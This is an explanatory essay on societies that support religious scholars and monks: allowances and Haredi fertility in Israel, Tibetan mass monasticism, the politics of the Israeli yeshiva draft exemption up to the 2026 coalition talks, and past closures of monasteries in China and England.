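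The average allowance for one more child was 363 shekels a month. It raised the chance that a woman would conceive in a given year by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of about 10 percent, a 7.8 percent increase in fertility. The effect was strongest among poorer families. In a separate test around the 2003 cut in allowances, the pregnancy rate in the poorest quarter of families fell by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points more than in the richest quarter.

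Haredi families responded too, even though their leaders discourage family planning. Before the cut, a mother of four could expect 782 shekels a month for a fifth child, and afterwards only 144. Cohen and colleagues estimate that this lowered her chance of conceiving in a given year by about 11 percent, or 2.6 percentage points from a base of 24 percent.

At the peak, the average Haredi woman had 7.3 births, 3.3 of them after the fourth. By a rough calculation, an 11 percent cut in those later births would lower that total by about 0.4, and smaller cuts for third and fourth children would add a little to the decline. The national rate actually fell by 1.1, so the allowances probably explain less than half of the decline, at least through their direct effect on parents.

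Some of the lost births might only have been postponed. *Financial Incentives and Fertility* (Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov, 2013), the published version, used data on more than 300,000 women and found that the allowance for an additional child raised births even among older women, who had little time left to make up a delay. Household income had only a small effect on births, and among poor families the effect was negative.

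### The influence of neighbours

A couple in Modi'in Illit who stop at three children will be conspicuous and may have to explain themselves to relatives and neighbours. Cohen and colleagues found signs of this pressure. Among Haredim, as among secular and religious Jews, a woman with fewer children than the local average was more likely to become pregnant. A secular woman with two children was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to become pregnant in a given year if three was normal in her area, from a base of 4 to 5 percent. Some of this difference may arise because couples who want many children move to neighbourhoods where large families are common.

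If couples copy one another, a small incentive can have a large effect. Suppose a new allowance makes each couple want 0.2 more children, and each couple also matches half of any change in its neighbours' average. The first 0.2 leads to another 0.1, then 0.05, and so on, until the average has risen by 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The numbers are invented, but a subsidy could have helped double the size of Ashkenazi Haredi families in this way without any one couple responding strongly to it. Manski and Mayshar (2002), in *Private and Social Incentives for Fertility*, pursue an explanation of this kind for the opposite fertility trends among Israel's religious and ethnic groups.

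Births can also fall further as smaller families become normal. Cohen and colleagues observed only the first two years or so after the 2003 cut in allowances, before that had time to happen, so the cut may eventually have lowered births by more than 0.4.

Parents may also gain standing from having many children, because their community honours large families. The evidence for this is weaker, since couples who simply want many children would behave the same way. Each child adds to the cost of marrying off children, which already strains Haredi parents. Regev and Miletzky attribute the fall in births partly to housing prices.

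### Does free time matter?

Israeli birth figures do not separate scholars' families from those of working men, but the Haredi streams can be compared as indirect evidence. Hasidic men face less pressure than Lithuanian men to stay in kollel, yet their wives have more children. Modi'in Illit, a largely Lithuanian town, had 7.1 births per woman in 2023, slightly fewer than Arad, which has a large Hasidic community.

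Haredi birth rates are lowest in cities such as Petah Tikva, at 4.4 children per woman, where more Haredim have joined the general job market and gone to college. Work may reduce births, but families who want a more open life and fewer children may also choose to move there. The father's job may not be what matters, since mothers in these families often have more education and better-paid work.

Communities abroad are a better test, because most of their men go on to work.

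| Community | Births per woman | What most men do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian Haredim, Israel | 6.6 | Study for many years |
| Hasidim, Israel | 7.0 | Study, then often work |
| Yiddish speakers, United States | 6.6 | Work after a few years of study |
| Haredim, Britain | 6 to 7 | Work after a few years of study |
| Pennsylvania Dutch speakers, United States | 6 to 7 | Work from their teens |
| Other Jews, Israel | 2.3 | Work |

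Haredi fathers with jobs have about as many children as those in full-time study, and both groups have about three times as many as other Israeli Jews. A father clearly does not need to be free from paid work to have a very large family. The estimates come from different years and methods, so gaps of half a child mean little.

Free time may still help a little. The Hasidic fertility rate is 0.4 higher in Israel than among Yiddish speakers in America, but Israel also provides more support for families and study. A kollel scholar has little more free time than an employee. The cases therefore show that busy parents can raise six or seven children, but they provide little evidence about parents whose days are mostly free.

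### Communities without children

Devotion to study or prayer does not by itself lead to large families. Catholic monks and nuns have no children, and neither did the celibate monks of Tibet. Celibate orders have to recruit all their new members from outside.

The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and have two or three today. Larger churches can recruit from millions of believers, but their religious orders also shrink when families become smaller or young people find other careers. The United States had about 180,000 Catholic nuns in 1965 and fewer than 40,000 in the early 2020s.

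The Haredim can lose members and still grow. Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5 percent of young Haredim leave the community. At 6.2 births per woman, an average of 5.4 children per mother would remain, well over twice the number needed to replace their parents. After allowing for people who leave and join, the population grows by 3.45 percent a year and doubles about every twenty years.

Growth at this rate is expensive for whoever pays for the study. A monastic order that cannot feed more monks can turn applicants away, but the Haredi community has to find a place for every son it raises to be a scholar. Small changes in family size also have large effects over time. Regev and Miletzky project about 5.1 million Haredim in 2065, or 23 percent of Israel's population, if the fertility rate stays at 6.2, and 3.8 million, or 18 percent, if it averages 5. The official projection that planners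 had used put the share at 32 percent.

### If nobody's time had a wage

Berman's explanation depends on wages, so most of it would not apply if nobody could earn one. Parents would not lose a salary by raising a child, and rules that make earning less attractive would no longer set Haredim apart. Prohibitions could still encourage large families, because parents would give up leisure to raise children, and a couple forbidden to travel widely or watch films would give up less of it than other couples.

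Subsidies would depend on policy. The Israeli evidence suggests that an equal income for every adult would have little effect on births, while a payment for each child would raise them somewhat. But even the generous allowances of the early 2000s added only a fraction of a child per Haredi family on average.

The expectation that everyone marries young and has many children is the cause of large Haredi families most likely to persist after labor is automated. Haredim share it in Israel, the United States and Britain, where their jobs and state support differ, and the Amish, who do ordinary work, have a similar expectation. A world without jobs might strengthen it, because young Haredi women would no longer need to delay marriage to qualify for a career.

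Automation would give secular couples more time, but it would not give them neighbours who expect large families, so the Haredi case gives little reason to predict a general rise in births. It gives more reason to predict that religious groups with large families would grow as a share of the population, provided most of their children still stayed in the group.

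## What happened when Tibet supported about a fifth of its men as monks?

Few societies have supported monks on the scale that Tibet did. From 1642 the Dalai Lamas, a line of monks whom Tibetans regard as reincarnations of one another, headed a government of monks and laymen in Lhasa. The government saw supporting monks as its main purpose. Tibetans measured their success by the number of monks, which *Tibetan Buddhism and Mass Monasticism* (Goldstein, 2010) compares to a modern country's GDP. In a 1946 letter to China, the government said that many nations had gained wealth and might, but only Tibet was dedicated to the well-being of humanity. The system ended after 1959, when China put down an uprising in Lhasa.

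### How many monks there were

Nobody took a reliable census of old Tibet, and the estimates cover different territories.

| Date | Origin of the figure | Monks | Share of males |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1694 | The Dalai Lama's chief minister | 97,538 | unknown |
| 1733 | Survey under China's Qing dynasty | 356,230 | unknown |
| Before 1923 | Archive list, central Tibet only | 81,998 | about 18% |
| 1951 | Tibetan government in exile | 115,000 | 20–30% |
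| 1950s | Chinese government | 120,000 | about 24% |

The 1733 count of monks is almost certainly too high. *Tibet's population* (1997), a Chinese account, gives a total population of 941,151 in 1734–36. If both counts covered the same area, three-quarters of all males would have been monks.

The two estimates for the 1950s are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because a large number of monks suits both sources. The exile government presents old Tibet as a deeply religious society, and Chinese official statements present its monasteries as a burden on the people. The usual guess of a quarter is older than this evidence. *Tibet and Turkestan*, an early Western account, reports it from a traveller who put the total at 500,000 monks, which would have been most of the adult men in the country.

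The best estimate comes from Ryavec and Bowman's *Comparing Historical Tibetan Population Estimates with the Monks and Nuns* (2021). They used a list of monasteries that the Tibetan historian Tsering Gyalpo compiled from archives in Lhasa. The list gives the number of monks but not the number of other people, so they estimated the population from the farmland. They assumed that barley grew on 70 percent of the fields, that a hectare yielded 1.5 to 2.2 tons, and that each person needed 320 kilograms a year for food, seed and fodder. At the lower yield, a hectare of farmland supported 0.7 × 1,500 / 320 = 3.3 people. The method gives about 1.2 million people for all of central Tibet.

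Ryavec and Bowman conclude that 18 percent of males were monks and 6 percent of females were nuns, although they had figures for nuns in only 18 districts. Their own totals suggest a lower share of monks, since 81,998 monks among 1.2 million people is 7 percent of the population, or about 14 percent of males. The list leaves out some areas, so the monks on it may have come from a smaller population, which would raise the share. But the monasteries around Lhasa also housed men from eastern Tibet and Mongolia, whom the local barley model does not count, and excluding them would lower it. A fifth of males is a reasonable middle figure, but the true share could have been between a seventh and a quarter.

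Even the lowest of these shares is far above those of most other societies. In medieval Europe, no more than 3 percent of men had religious occupations. In Israel, about 3 percent of males are in yeshivas and kollels. In Thailand, also a Buddhist country, only 1 to 2 percent of males were monks, and most did not stay for life. Even if every man spent one year of a sixty-year life in a monastery, only 1.7 percent of males would be monks at any time. Goldstein believes Tibet had the largest proportion of full-time celibate monks in the modern world. Mongolia, which followed the same form of Buddhism, may have had a larger share of men in religious orders in the early twentieth century, but many of them married and lived at home.

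### How a boy became a monk

Parents usually brought a boy to the monastery between the ages of 6 and 12, before he could have had sexual relations with girls. They rarely asked what he wanted. The monastery asked him only as a formality, and if he ran away, it sent older monks to fetch him. If he reached home, his parents usually scolded him and sent him back.

The monasteries had no canteens, so each boy needed an adult to feed him. His parents looked for an older monk to take him into a household, and the boy did chores in return. Many of these households lasted until the older man died and the younger one inherited the apartment. Goldstein mentions only in a footnote that some older monks had sexual relations with the boys in their care.

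Parents earned religious merit by giving a son to a monastery, and the boy gained a respected position with less hard labor than farming required. Some parents had promised a sick child to the monastery if he recovered. Others wanted to keep the family's land undivided. In much of rural Tibet, several brothers married one wife so that each generation produced a single set of heirs, and a brother too young to join the marriage could become a monk. Poor families who sent a son away had one fewer child to feed. A steward at Drepung, the largest monastery, found an aunt living with more children than livestock and brought two of her sons to Lhasa. Some monasteries could also conscript boys as a tax when their numbers fell.

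Nobody chose these boys for their piety or intelligence. In that respect, the monks were more like the whole population of a post-labor economy than the men who stay in a kollel are.

### Who paid

The great monasteries were rich. According to Chinese statistics from 1959, monasteries and lamas held 37 percent of Tibet's cultivated land. Drepung monastery is said to have owned 185 estates and 20,000 serfs, who farmed its land without wages. It also lent money and grain at high interest.

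These figures come from the Chinese government, which justifies its rule partly by describing old Tibet as a feudal society that exploited its peasants. The historian of Buddhism Georges Dreyfus notes that scholars also disagree about the word "serfdom," which Goldstein uses. Ryavec and Bowman reject the feudal label, arguing that if limits on peasants' movement made Tibet feudal, China today would be feudal too, since it restricts where Tibetans can travel. Whatever the right term, peasants supplied much of the monasteries' income through their labor and debts.

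Goldstein thinks Drepung could have fed all of its monks from this income. But it spent much of the money on prayer assemblies, where thousands of monks chanted for the benefit of humanity and drank butter tea at the monastery's expense. A monk's salary did not cover his food, so he also relied on alms, his family and his own work. The government once set a limit of 7,700 monks, but Drepung ignored it and had about 10,000 by the 1950s.

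### How many monks studied

*The monastery rules* (Jansen 2015) opens with a question from Spencer Chapman, a British mountaineer who reached Lhasa in the 1930s: "How on earth do all these thousands of monks spend their time?" Most of the monks did not spend their time studying. Only about 10 percent of Drepung's monks followed its formal curriculum of Buddhist philosophy. At Sera, another great monastery near Lhasa, about a quarter of the monks in the philosophical colleges were studying in the 1950s.

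Many of the others could read only one or two prayer books, and some could not read at all. They had a few duties in their early years and were then free to do as they liked within the monastic rules. They worked as tailors, doctors, traders and servants to other monks, or left at harvest time to work for farmers. Some ran the monastery's kitchens and estates, and some did very little.

If 18 percent of Tibetan males were monks and between a tenth and a quarter of those monks studied, scholars made up 2 to 5 percent of males. The lower end is more likely, because small monasteries had less to offer a scholar. Tibet supported about six times the share of its men that Israel does, but the share in serious study was probably no larger. Ryavec and Bowman write that Tibet employed up to 12 percent of its population as academics, but that figure counts every monk and nun, including the cooks and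 the illiterate.

The scholars' course took about fifteen years. Three times a day they met in a walled park to debate. One monk sat and defended a position while another stood over him and attacked it. Those who finished could take the examination for the degree of *geshe*, roughly a doctorate in theology, and the strongest candidates debated in public at a festival in Lhasa. Some of the scholars had grown up in distant monasteries and come to Drepung as young men to study. Among monks whose parents had placed them there as boys, probably fewer than 10 percent studied.

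Scholars were also among the poorest monks, because they had no time to earn money and the monastery paid them nothing extra. Monks at Drepung told stories of famous scholars who ate their barley flour with water because they could not afford tea.

The fighting monks, or *dobdo*, were at the other extreme. *A Study of the Ldab Ldob* (Goldstein, 1964) describes how they hitched up their pleated robes, grew a lock of hair behind each ear and darkened their eyes with soot and butter grease to look fierce. They held boulder-throwing contests, which the Buddhist news site Buddhistdoor describes as a way to keep aggressive men occupied. A lama who had trained at Sera recalled that his dobdo uncle beat him for being too eager to study.

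In 1958 reformers at Gomang, one of Drepung's colleges, tried to get more monks to study. The college expected an abbot to produce 60 geshes in his six-year term, but it was producing two to four a year, and only 100 to 200 of its more than 4,000 monks were studying. The reformers persuaded the abbot to pay the monks' salaries in the debating park. Monks would only have to sit through the prayers beforehand, not study or debate, but the reformers hoped that some would become interested. The college's administrators protested, and the ordinary monks joined them. A mob dragged three of the reformers out of a meeting, tied them to pillars and beat them. The government freed the men but expelled the leaders of both sides, and the monks did not have to collect their pay in the park.

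Most monks at Drepung thought that scholars studied for their own benefit and deserved no special treatment. A monk received the same salary whether or not he studied, and he did not have to pass any examinations to stay. A kollel, by contrast, pays a man for his hours of study, and his neighbours honour him for his learning. The comparison suggests that support without conditions turns few men into scholars, even in a society that values religion above all else.

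Tibetan monks did not have the kind of free time that people in a post-labor economy would have. Many spent their time earning their food, and studying made them poorer. Monks who had barely learned to read as boys could not easily take up philosophy at 20. With a secure income and a modern education, more than a tenth of the monks might have studied.

### Monks against the army and the schools

Monastic leaders believed that the state existed to serve religion, so they felt obliged to intervene when they thought the government was harming religion. After the Qing dynasty fell, Tibet expelled the Chinese troops in Lhasa, but the new Chinese republic still claimed Tibet. Young aristocrats led by Tsarong, a favourite of the thirteenth Dalai Lama, urged him to build a modern army. He agreed, sent officers to train with the British and let a British schoolmaster open an English school in the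 town of Gyantse.

*The Snow Lion and the Dragon* (Goldstein, 1997) describes how conservatives defeated this programme. New taxes for the army fell on the monasteries and aristocratic families that held most of the land. Religious leaders also associated modern ways with atheism. They argued that centuries of coexistence with China had not harmed Buddhism, so Tibet had no need to change. Conservative officials persuaded the Dalai Lama that the officers threatened his own authority, and in the mid-1920s he demoted them and closed the school. In 1946 the government opened another modern school, this time in Lhasa, but it closed within weeks after monks threatened to hurt the pupils.

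Goldstein believes the reversal of the 1920s deprived Tibet of its best chance to build a state that could defend itself and win foreign support. In 1947 government troops fought the monks of Sera over who should be regent for the young fourteenth Dalai Lama. When China invaded in October 1950, the Tibetan army was badly armed and badly led, and Tibet accepted Chinese rule the following year.

There is strong evidence that monks helped to weaken the army, but it is much less clear that a better army would have kept Tibet independent. Tibet had about a million people and faced an army that had just won the Chinese civil war. Goldstein's own comparison with Mongolia also suggests that foreign support was the deciding factor. Mongolia became independent after the Second World War because the Soviet Union insisted on it, while Britain and the United States continued to treat Tibet as part of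 China.

### The dispute over Goldstein's history

In *Black Annals*, the Tibetan writer Jamyang Norbu argues that Goldstein's 1989 book, *A History of Modern Tibet*, makes old Tibet look more decadent and divided than it was. The book devotes nearly sixty pages to the conflict that ended in about two weeks of fighting at Sera, but one paragraph to the war of 1917–18, in which the new army defeated Chinese forces in eastern Tibet. That victory let Tibet hold much of the region until 1950. Norbu also quotes Hugh Richardson, a former British representative in Lhasa, who called the book's postscript "shameful" for passing over the 1959 uprising and the destruction that followed.

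Norbu blames the army's decline largely on Lungshar, an ambitious lay official whom Goldstein presents as a reformer. Norbu argues that Lungshar alarmed the National Assembly in 1920 with rumours of a military coup and later had Tsarong removed as commander. He objects that the favourable view of Lungshar comes largely from Lungshar's sons, one of whom published a memoir in a series produced under Chinese supervision.

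The criticism of Goldstein's proportions is fair, and the 1918 victory shows that a country with this many monks could still field a capable army. But Norbu also says that Lungshar's constant allies were conservative monks who wanted to stop modernization. The two historians disagree about who led the opposition to the army but agree that the monasteries took part.

### Meaning, standing and population

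No survey asked Tibetan monks before 1959 whether they were content. Monks who had run away as boys later laughed with Goldstein about how foolish they had been, but these were men who had stayed in the end, and they spoke to him long after China had dismantled the system. Adult monks could leave, and there is no count of how many did. Staying did not necessarily mean a monk was happy, because a man who left had no claim to his family's farm, owed labor to his lord again and lost the respect that monks enjoyed.

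There is better evidence on the monks' social standing. Tibetans ranked any monk above any layman, and one monk told Goldstein that whatever leans against a golden mountain turns to gold. Drepung's monks said of the variety among them, "In the ocean there are fishes and frogs." A man with no gift for study could therefore have an honoured place, which a similar Lithuanian Haredi man usually lacks. This respect depended on a shared belief that giving up family life was valuable in itself, not on achievement.

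The population barely grew. According to the Chinese account, it rose from 941,151 in the 1730s to about 1 million in 1951, or 6 percent in more than two centuries, far slower than the Haredi population grows today. Male celibacy does not reduce births much if the women these men might have married marry someone else. In Tibet many women did not marry, because brothers often shared a wife, and about a quarter of women aged 20 to 40 were unmarried. Some of these women had children, but probably fewer than wives did. Disease and poor harvests may also have slowed growth, and the count from the 1730s is too uncertain to show how much of the slow growth was due to monasticism.

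## Does supporting a large body of scholars make a state more stable?

Tibet's monks helped to stop their government from building an army. In Israel, which has a strong army, the dispute is over who must serve. The deferment for yeshiva students has been part of coalition bargaining for most of the country's history. In May 2019 Avigdor Lieberman, a secular politician, refused to join a government that would soften a bill on drafting Haredim, which forced a second election that year, in September.

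### From 400 students to 62,500

In 1948 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, agreed to exempt 400 yeshiva students from military service at the request of Agudat Yisrael, a Haredi party. The Holocaust had destroyed Europe's great yeshivas, and the party wanted to save what remained. According to a 2025 Hoover Institution history, Ben-Gurion wanted the students to have basic training so that they could fight in an emergency, but nobody enforced this condition. The conscription law of 1949 let the defence minister exempt citizens, and Ben-Gurion, who was also defence minister, used it to continue the arrangement.

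A decade later, Ben-Gurion had second thoughts. Israel Hayom's *A Tal Tale* describes his heated exchange of letters in 1958 with the chief rabbi, Yitzhak Halevi Herzog. Ben-Gurion asked whether it was right for one mother's son to die defending the country while another's studied in safety. The exemption survived with new rules, listed in a timeline by the Israel Democracy Institute. A student who left yeshiva by 25 had to enlist, one who left between 25 and 29 served three months and then reserve duty, and one who left later went straight into the reserves. This gave students a reason to stay in yeshiva until their late twenties.

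After the war of 1967 the government capped new deferments at 800 a year. The cap was lifted in 1977, when Likud, the main party of the right, first won power. JTA's *Army exemptions for yeshiva students come under scrutiny* reports that a subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, explained the change by the new government's need for Agudat Yisrael to secure its majority. The table combines JTA's figure with later ones from Hiddush's *Face the Facts*. Hiddush campaigns against the exemption, but its counts follow the same general trend as the official ones.

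| Date | Students with a deferment |
|---|---|
| 1948 | 400 |
| 1980s | about 17,000 |
| 2005 | 45,500 |
| 2009 | 57,800 |
| 2010 | 62,500 |

Births explain only a small part of this growth. If the number of students had risen by 4 percent a year, about as fast as the Haredi population has grown in recent decades, 400 students would have become roughly 4,500 by 2010. The actual figure was nearly fourteen times that. Most of the rise came from the change described earlier, in which study, once limited to an elite, became normal for young men.

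### The courts step in

In 1998 the High Court ruled that a minister could not keep exempting so many people from military service without a law from the Knesset. The next year Labor, the main party of the left, formed a government with both Haredi parties and promised to write the deferment into law, according to the Floersheimer Institute for Policy Studies. The law passed in 2002. The court struck it down in 2012 because it had not brought about equal service, and struck down its successor in 2017. The Knesset kept extending the last arrangement until it lapsed in June 2023.

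The government then told the army not to draft yeshiva students for another nine months while it prepared a new law. Hamas attacked during that period, in October. On June 25, 2024, nine justices ruled unanimously that the state had to draft the students like anyone else, writing that in wartime "the burden of inequality is more acute than ever." According to the Library of Congress' *High Court Rules That State Must Draft Yeshiva Students to the Military* (2024), they also found that without an exemption in law the state had no legal basis for subsidizing the study of men liable for service. The Jewish Press (2024) pointed out that five of the nine usually lean conservative.

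The ruling quickly reduced the number of funded students but produced few soldiers. The army said it urgently needed 12,000 recruits. About 80,000 Haredi men aged 18 to 24 were eligible and had not enlisted, so about one in seven of them would have filled the gap. In July 2025 both Haredi parties left Benjamin Netanyahu's cabinet because it had not passed a new exemption.

The Haredi parties won more concessions in the summer of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Could Netanyahu’s haredi draft deal cost him Israel’s election?* describes how United Torah Judaism, the party of Ashkenazi Haredim, and Shas, its Sephardi counterpart, withheld their votes on key bills until the coalition acted. On July 14 the Knesset voted 58 to 54 to freeze the arrest and prosecution of Haredi men who evade the draft. The coalition also pushed a basic law on Torah study, which would make the students' status much harder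 for judges to overturn. Israel has no single written constitution, and its basic laws serve much the same purpose. The High Court temporarily blocked the legislation. The Knesset also lengthened compulsory service from 30 months to 32 for conscripts, while the Haredi men stayed at home.

Netanyahu's coalition then lost ground in the polls nearly every week. The election was on October 27, and Globes' *Count complete* (2026) gives the result as 53 seats for the coalition, 48 for the opposition that campaigned for change and 19 for the Arab parties. Shas fell from 11 seats to 6, while United Torah Judaism kept its 7. No bloc won the 61 seats needed for a majority in the 120-member Knesset.

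### Yashar and United Torah Judaism

The president gave the first chance to form a government to Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who lost a son in the Gaza war. He leads Yashar, the largest party in the opposition bloc. During the campaign he had called conscription the one issue on which he would not compromise, according to Israel National News' *United Torah Judaism demands draft exemption without targets or sanctions* (2026), published when Yashar and United Torah Judaism met at the end of November.

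By December 3 their negotiators had a framework. The Jerusalem Post's *Yashar, UTJ advance plans to enshrine haredi IDF draft exemption* reported that a new basic law would protect the exemption and set out the rights of people who serve. Yitzhak Goldknopf, who heads UTJ's Hasidic faction, said the same day that nothing was final and that the rabbis would decide. According to Israel National News' *How a draft exemption for haredi yeshiva students will become law* (2026), Yashar stressed that the deal also requires any man who is not studying to enlist.

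Reports conflict on the deal's draft requirements. On December 3, i24NEWS's *Eisenkot agrees with UTJ on Torah study law, 50% Haredi draft target* (2026) reported a 50% draft target. Three days later, The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot expected to announce government today as UTJ rabbis delay decision* said that Yashar had given up binding targets and any limit on the number of exemptions. Raz Nizri, whom the negotiators had hired to make the framework legally sound, thinks the High Court will reject it, but the lawyers who wrote two opinions for United Torah Judaism consider it highly likely to survive.

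Eisenkot told the president late on December 6 that he would present a government, although he had no agreement with the Haredim yet. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot’s Yashar pledges Basic Law on yeshiva draft exemptions within 90 days* (2026) set out the timetable the next day. The basic law would pass within 90 days but take effect only after a separate conscription law. Nobody has written that second law yet, and its first vote would be within six months. If the coalition missed a deadline, United Torah Judaism could vote as it liked. Eisenkot would vote to dissolve the Knesset if the coalition failed to back the conscription law. A committee would have to review the law if too few men enlisted.

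In the latest news, from December 8, Dov Lando, the senior Lithuanian rabbi, told UTJ to complete the deal to join the government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UTJ's Rabbi Lando gives green light to join Gadi Eisenkot-led government*. Moshe Hillel Hirsch, the rabbi who told working Haredi men that they belonged, had been more critical and abstained. Shas was reportedly preparing to stay out. The Knesset was not due to vote on the government before December 10.

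### How seven seats can decide a government

Eisenkot could count on 47 seats after one of his allied parties split. With 7 from United Torah Judaism and 8 from Ra'am, the more moderate Arab party, he would have 62, a majority. Without United Torah Judaism he would have 55 and would need the other Arab list, which several of his own lawmakers refuse to rely on. A party with under 6 percent of the seats could therefore ask for a constitutional guarantee, and Eisenkot's negotiators told angry colleagues that changing the government required concessions.

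Berman described this position in the same 1999 paper that argued for replacing yeshiva stipends with job training. Israeli voters were evenly split over foreign policy, and the Haredi parties cared mainly about religious questions and support for their own community, so they could credibly threaten to join either side. Governments led by Likud in 1977 and Labor in 1999 both gave way on the draft, which supports this account. The threat had looked less credible in recent years, when both Haredi parties stayed loyal to Netanyahu. Some in Hirsch's circle still warn that breaking with the right could leave the Haredim without an exemption or allies.

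Berman also explains why such parties form. He starts from Adam Smith, who admired Pennsylvania because its law favoured no sect, even though Quakers were the largest group there. Smith thought that a sect that can expect nothing special from the state has no reason to get involved with it. By the same logic, a state that pays benefits to one group gives that group a reason to organize. If a party won a billion shekels in benefits, the money would be worth 100 shekels each to about ten million Israelis, or about 690 each if paid only to 1.45 million Haredim. A Haredi voter would therefore gain almost seven times as much from a party that bargains for Haredim alone.

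Between 1992 and 2022, the Haredi parties' combined vote share rose from 8.2 to 14.1 percent and their seats from 10 to 18. The incentive Berman describes probably contributed, but the community was also growing, and Shas wins many votes from Sephardim who are not Haredi. In 2026 the two parties fell back to 13 seats but kept their bargaining power, which depends mostly on how evenly the other parties are divided.

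Berman's remedy is a rule like the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to favour a religion, combined with welfare for anyone in need. Under such a rule, politicians could not win special payments for their voters. He writes in support that the successful democracies of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, have all avoided religious parties, but this is wrong as it stands, since Christian Democrats governed West Germany and Italy for decades. The Netherlands, which has had several religious parties, supports a narrower version of his argument. Since 1917 the Dutch state has funded religious and secular schools on the same terms, so no party has to win its schools' budget again in every coalition.

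### A quarter of the country

The dispute will grow with the Haredi population. In *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, Tercatin reports the state statistics bureau's projection that Haredim will make up 24.4 percent of Israelis in 2050. The Israel Democracy Institute projects 22 percent. Regev and Miletzky, who count fewer Haredim today, expect the share to rise more slowly, so the rise is more certain than its timing.

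The Haredi share of young people liable for the draft matters more to the army. It is already 23.5 percent, because Haredim are younger than other Israelis and the army does not conscript most Arab citizens. The institute expects it to be 33 percent in 2040 and 40 percent in 2050.

If no Haredim serve and everyone else does, the share of each year's group that serves would fall from 76.5 percent today to 60 percent in 2050. If the army's needs also grow in step with the number of people liable, each conscript would have to serve 76.5 / 60 = 1.275 times as long, or about 41 months instead of 32. Some Haredim do serve, and the army could also make up the difference with reservists, professional soldiers or machines, so 41 months is an upper estimate rather than a forecast.

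The institute estimates that by 2050 the economy could lose more than 10 percent of its potential output per person if Haredi schooling and work stay as they are, compared with a future in which Haredim study and work like other Jews. Few people expect Haredim to catch up fully within 25 years. The projected effect on employment is smaller than the effect on output. The national employment rate would fall from 78.1 to 75.8 percent if nothing changes and rise to 79 percent if Haredim catch up. Most of the lost output must therefore come from lower productivity, since Haredim would hold jobs that need less education.

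### The case for the exemption

Haredi leaders believe the students help defend the country by studying. The Talmud teaches that Torah protects those who study it. In these leaders' view, a full study hall helps keep soldiers alive, and a student who left it for the army would make the country less safe.

They also argue from precedent. Defenders of the kollel cite a passage in Maimonides about living as the tribe of Levi did. The same passage says that Levi did not go to war like the rest of Israel. If it justifies living on support, it seems to justify staying out of the army too.

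The most practical argument against enlistment is that an 18-year-old who spends nearly three years among secular soldiers, away from his teachers and at the age when most people who leave the community do so, may not come home Haredi. Berman's model gives a reason to take this fear seriously, since the army would take young men out of the community's test of commitment at its most important stage. At a demonstration outside a Jerusalem recruitment office in April 2026, one sign read "We will die and not enlist." Goldknopf complained during the coalition talks that Torah students were in prison.

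The argument from protection cannot persuade anyone who does not believe that study protects the country, and many religious Jews who believe it also serve in the army. Religious-Zionist yeshivas have combined study with a shortened term in combat units since the 1960s. Their rabbis cite the Mishnah's rule that in a war of obligation even a bridegroom leaves his chamber to fight. The fear of losing sons to secular life is harder to answer, and the army has set up separate Haredi units partly to address it.

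### The case against it

Eisenkot's own lawmakers made the opposing case when they heard the terms on December 3. Yoram Cohen, a former head of the security service Shin Bet, called the framework a capitulation. Israel National News' *Anger in Eisenkot's party* (2026) quotes another lawmaker, Elyasaf Peretz, asking, "How will we be able to look combat soldiers in the eye?" Others told i24NEWS that the deal was spitting in the faces of those who serve (*Eisenkot’s conscription deal sparks Yashar backlash over sweeping exemptions*, 2026).

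Several of the critics are Orthodox themselves, so the criticism was not simply a secular attack on religion. They object that one family's son risks his life and another's does not, although both are citizens. Ben-Gurion made the same objection in 1958. The army's shortage of soldiers strengthens it, because conscripts and reservists have to cover for the men who do not serve.

They add that many of the exempt men are not studying. This gives the state the same free-rider problem as the club in Berman's model. Yashar wanted biometric attendance checks and a public call from the rabbis for men who were not studying to enlist. *As mandate nears expiry, Eisenkot weighs seeking more time to form government* (Baruch, 2026) reports that the rabbis demanded an exemption for anyone registered at a yeshiva and opposed any monitoring. An exemption on those terms would attract young men who want the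 benefit without the study. Even the rabbis who backed the deal have not publicly called on those men to serve.

### Money or risk?

Grievances about money and grievances about duty are easy to confuse because both are about fairness. The money grievances concern stipends, discounts, daycare subsidies and the taxes that men without jobs do not pay, and the duty grievances concern time, injury and death. Recent events help to separate the two.

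The state stopped funding most draft-age students after the 2024 ruling, but anger about their exemption did not subside and shaped the next election. The state still pays stipends to older kollel men who are permanently exempt, and this caused far less conflict. In the published accounts of the December meeting, Yashar's lawmakers objected on behalf of soldiers and did not mention the cost of the yeshivas.

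The framework's benefits are meant to compensate people who serve for the unequal duty, but they did not satisfy the critics. Some critics may accept more generous terms, though money is an awkward way to compensate a bereaved family, and conscripts cannot refuse the arrangement.

Exemptions from military service do not always cause this much anger. Most Arab citizens of Israel are not drafted either, and no government has fallen over it. Haredi women are also exempt, and few people object. Jewish Israelis seem to resent an exemption most when they think the exempt belong to the group that should share the danger, and when the exempt help to govern, as Haredi parties did in the cabinet that sent other Israelis to fight in Gaza.

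The grievance about money may look minor here only because it is less urgent. War made the question of risk urgent, and a long peace would give voters more time to think about taxes. The fiscal burden also grows as the Haredi share of the population grows.

### Three states that ended their support

Other governments have decided that they were supporting too many monks or scholars. Three closures left good records, and their scale is as follows.

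| State | What it closed | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| China, 845 | More than 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller temples | 260,500 monks and nuns |
| England, 1536–1541 | Nearly 900 religious houses | About 12,000 monks, canons, friars and nuns |
| Korea, 1871 | All but 47 of more than 600 academies | Unknown |

The Chinese figures may be inflated, because they come from an edict in which Emperor Wuzong of the Tang dynasty announced his success. If they are accurate, he returned one monk or nun to lay life for every nineteen households on the tax registers, and freed 150,000 temple slaves, who became taxpayers. He argued mainly on economic grounds that when one man does not farm, others go hungry, and that the monks ate and wore what other people produced. Wuzong, a Daoist, also condemned Buddhism as foreign.

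Monks in China paid no tax and did no forced labor for the state, so people could escape both by being ordained, and after a major rebellion in the 750s officials had raised money by selling ordination certificates. Emperor Wuzong closed the monasteries soon after costly campaigns against the Uyghurs and a rebellious province. The monks could not fight back, but the Japanese monk Ennin, who was travelling in China, wrote that several military governors north of the Yellow River refused to carry out the orders. Wuzong died in 846, and his successor let the monasteries reopen.

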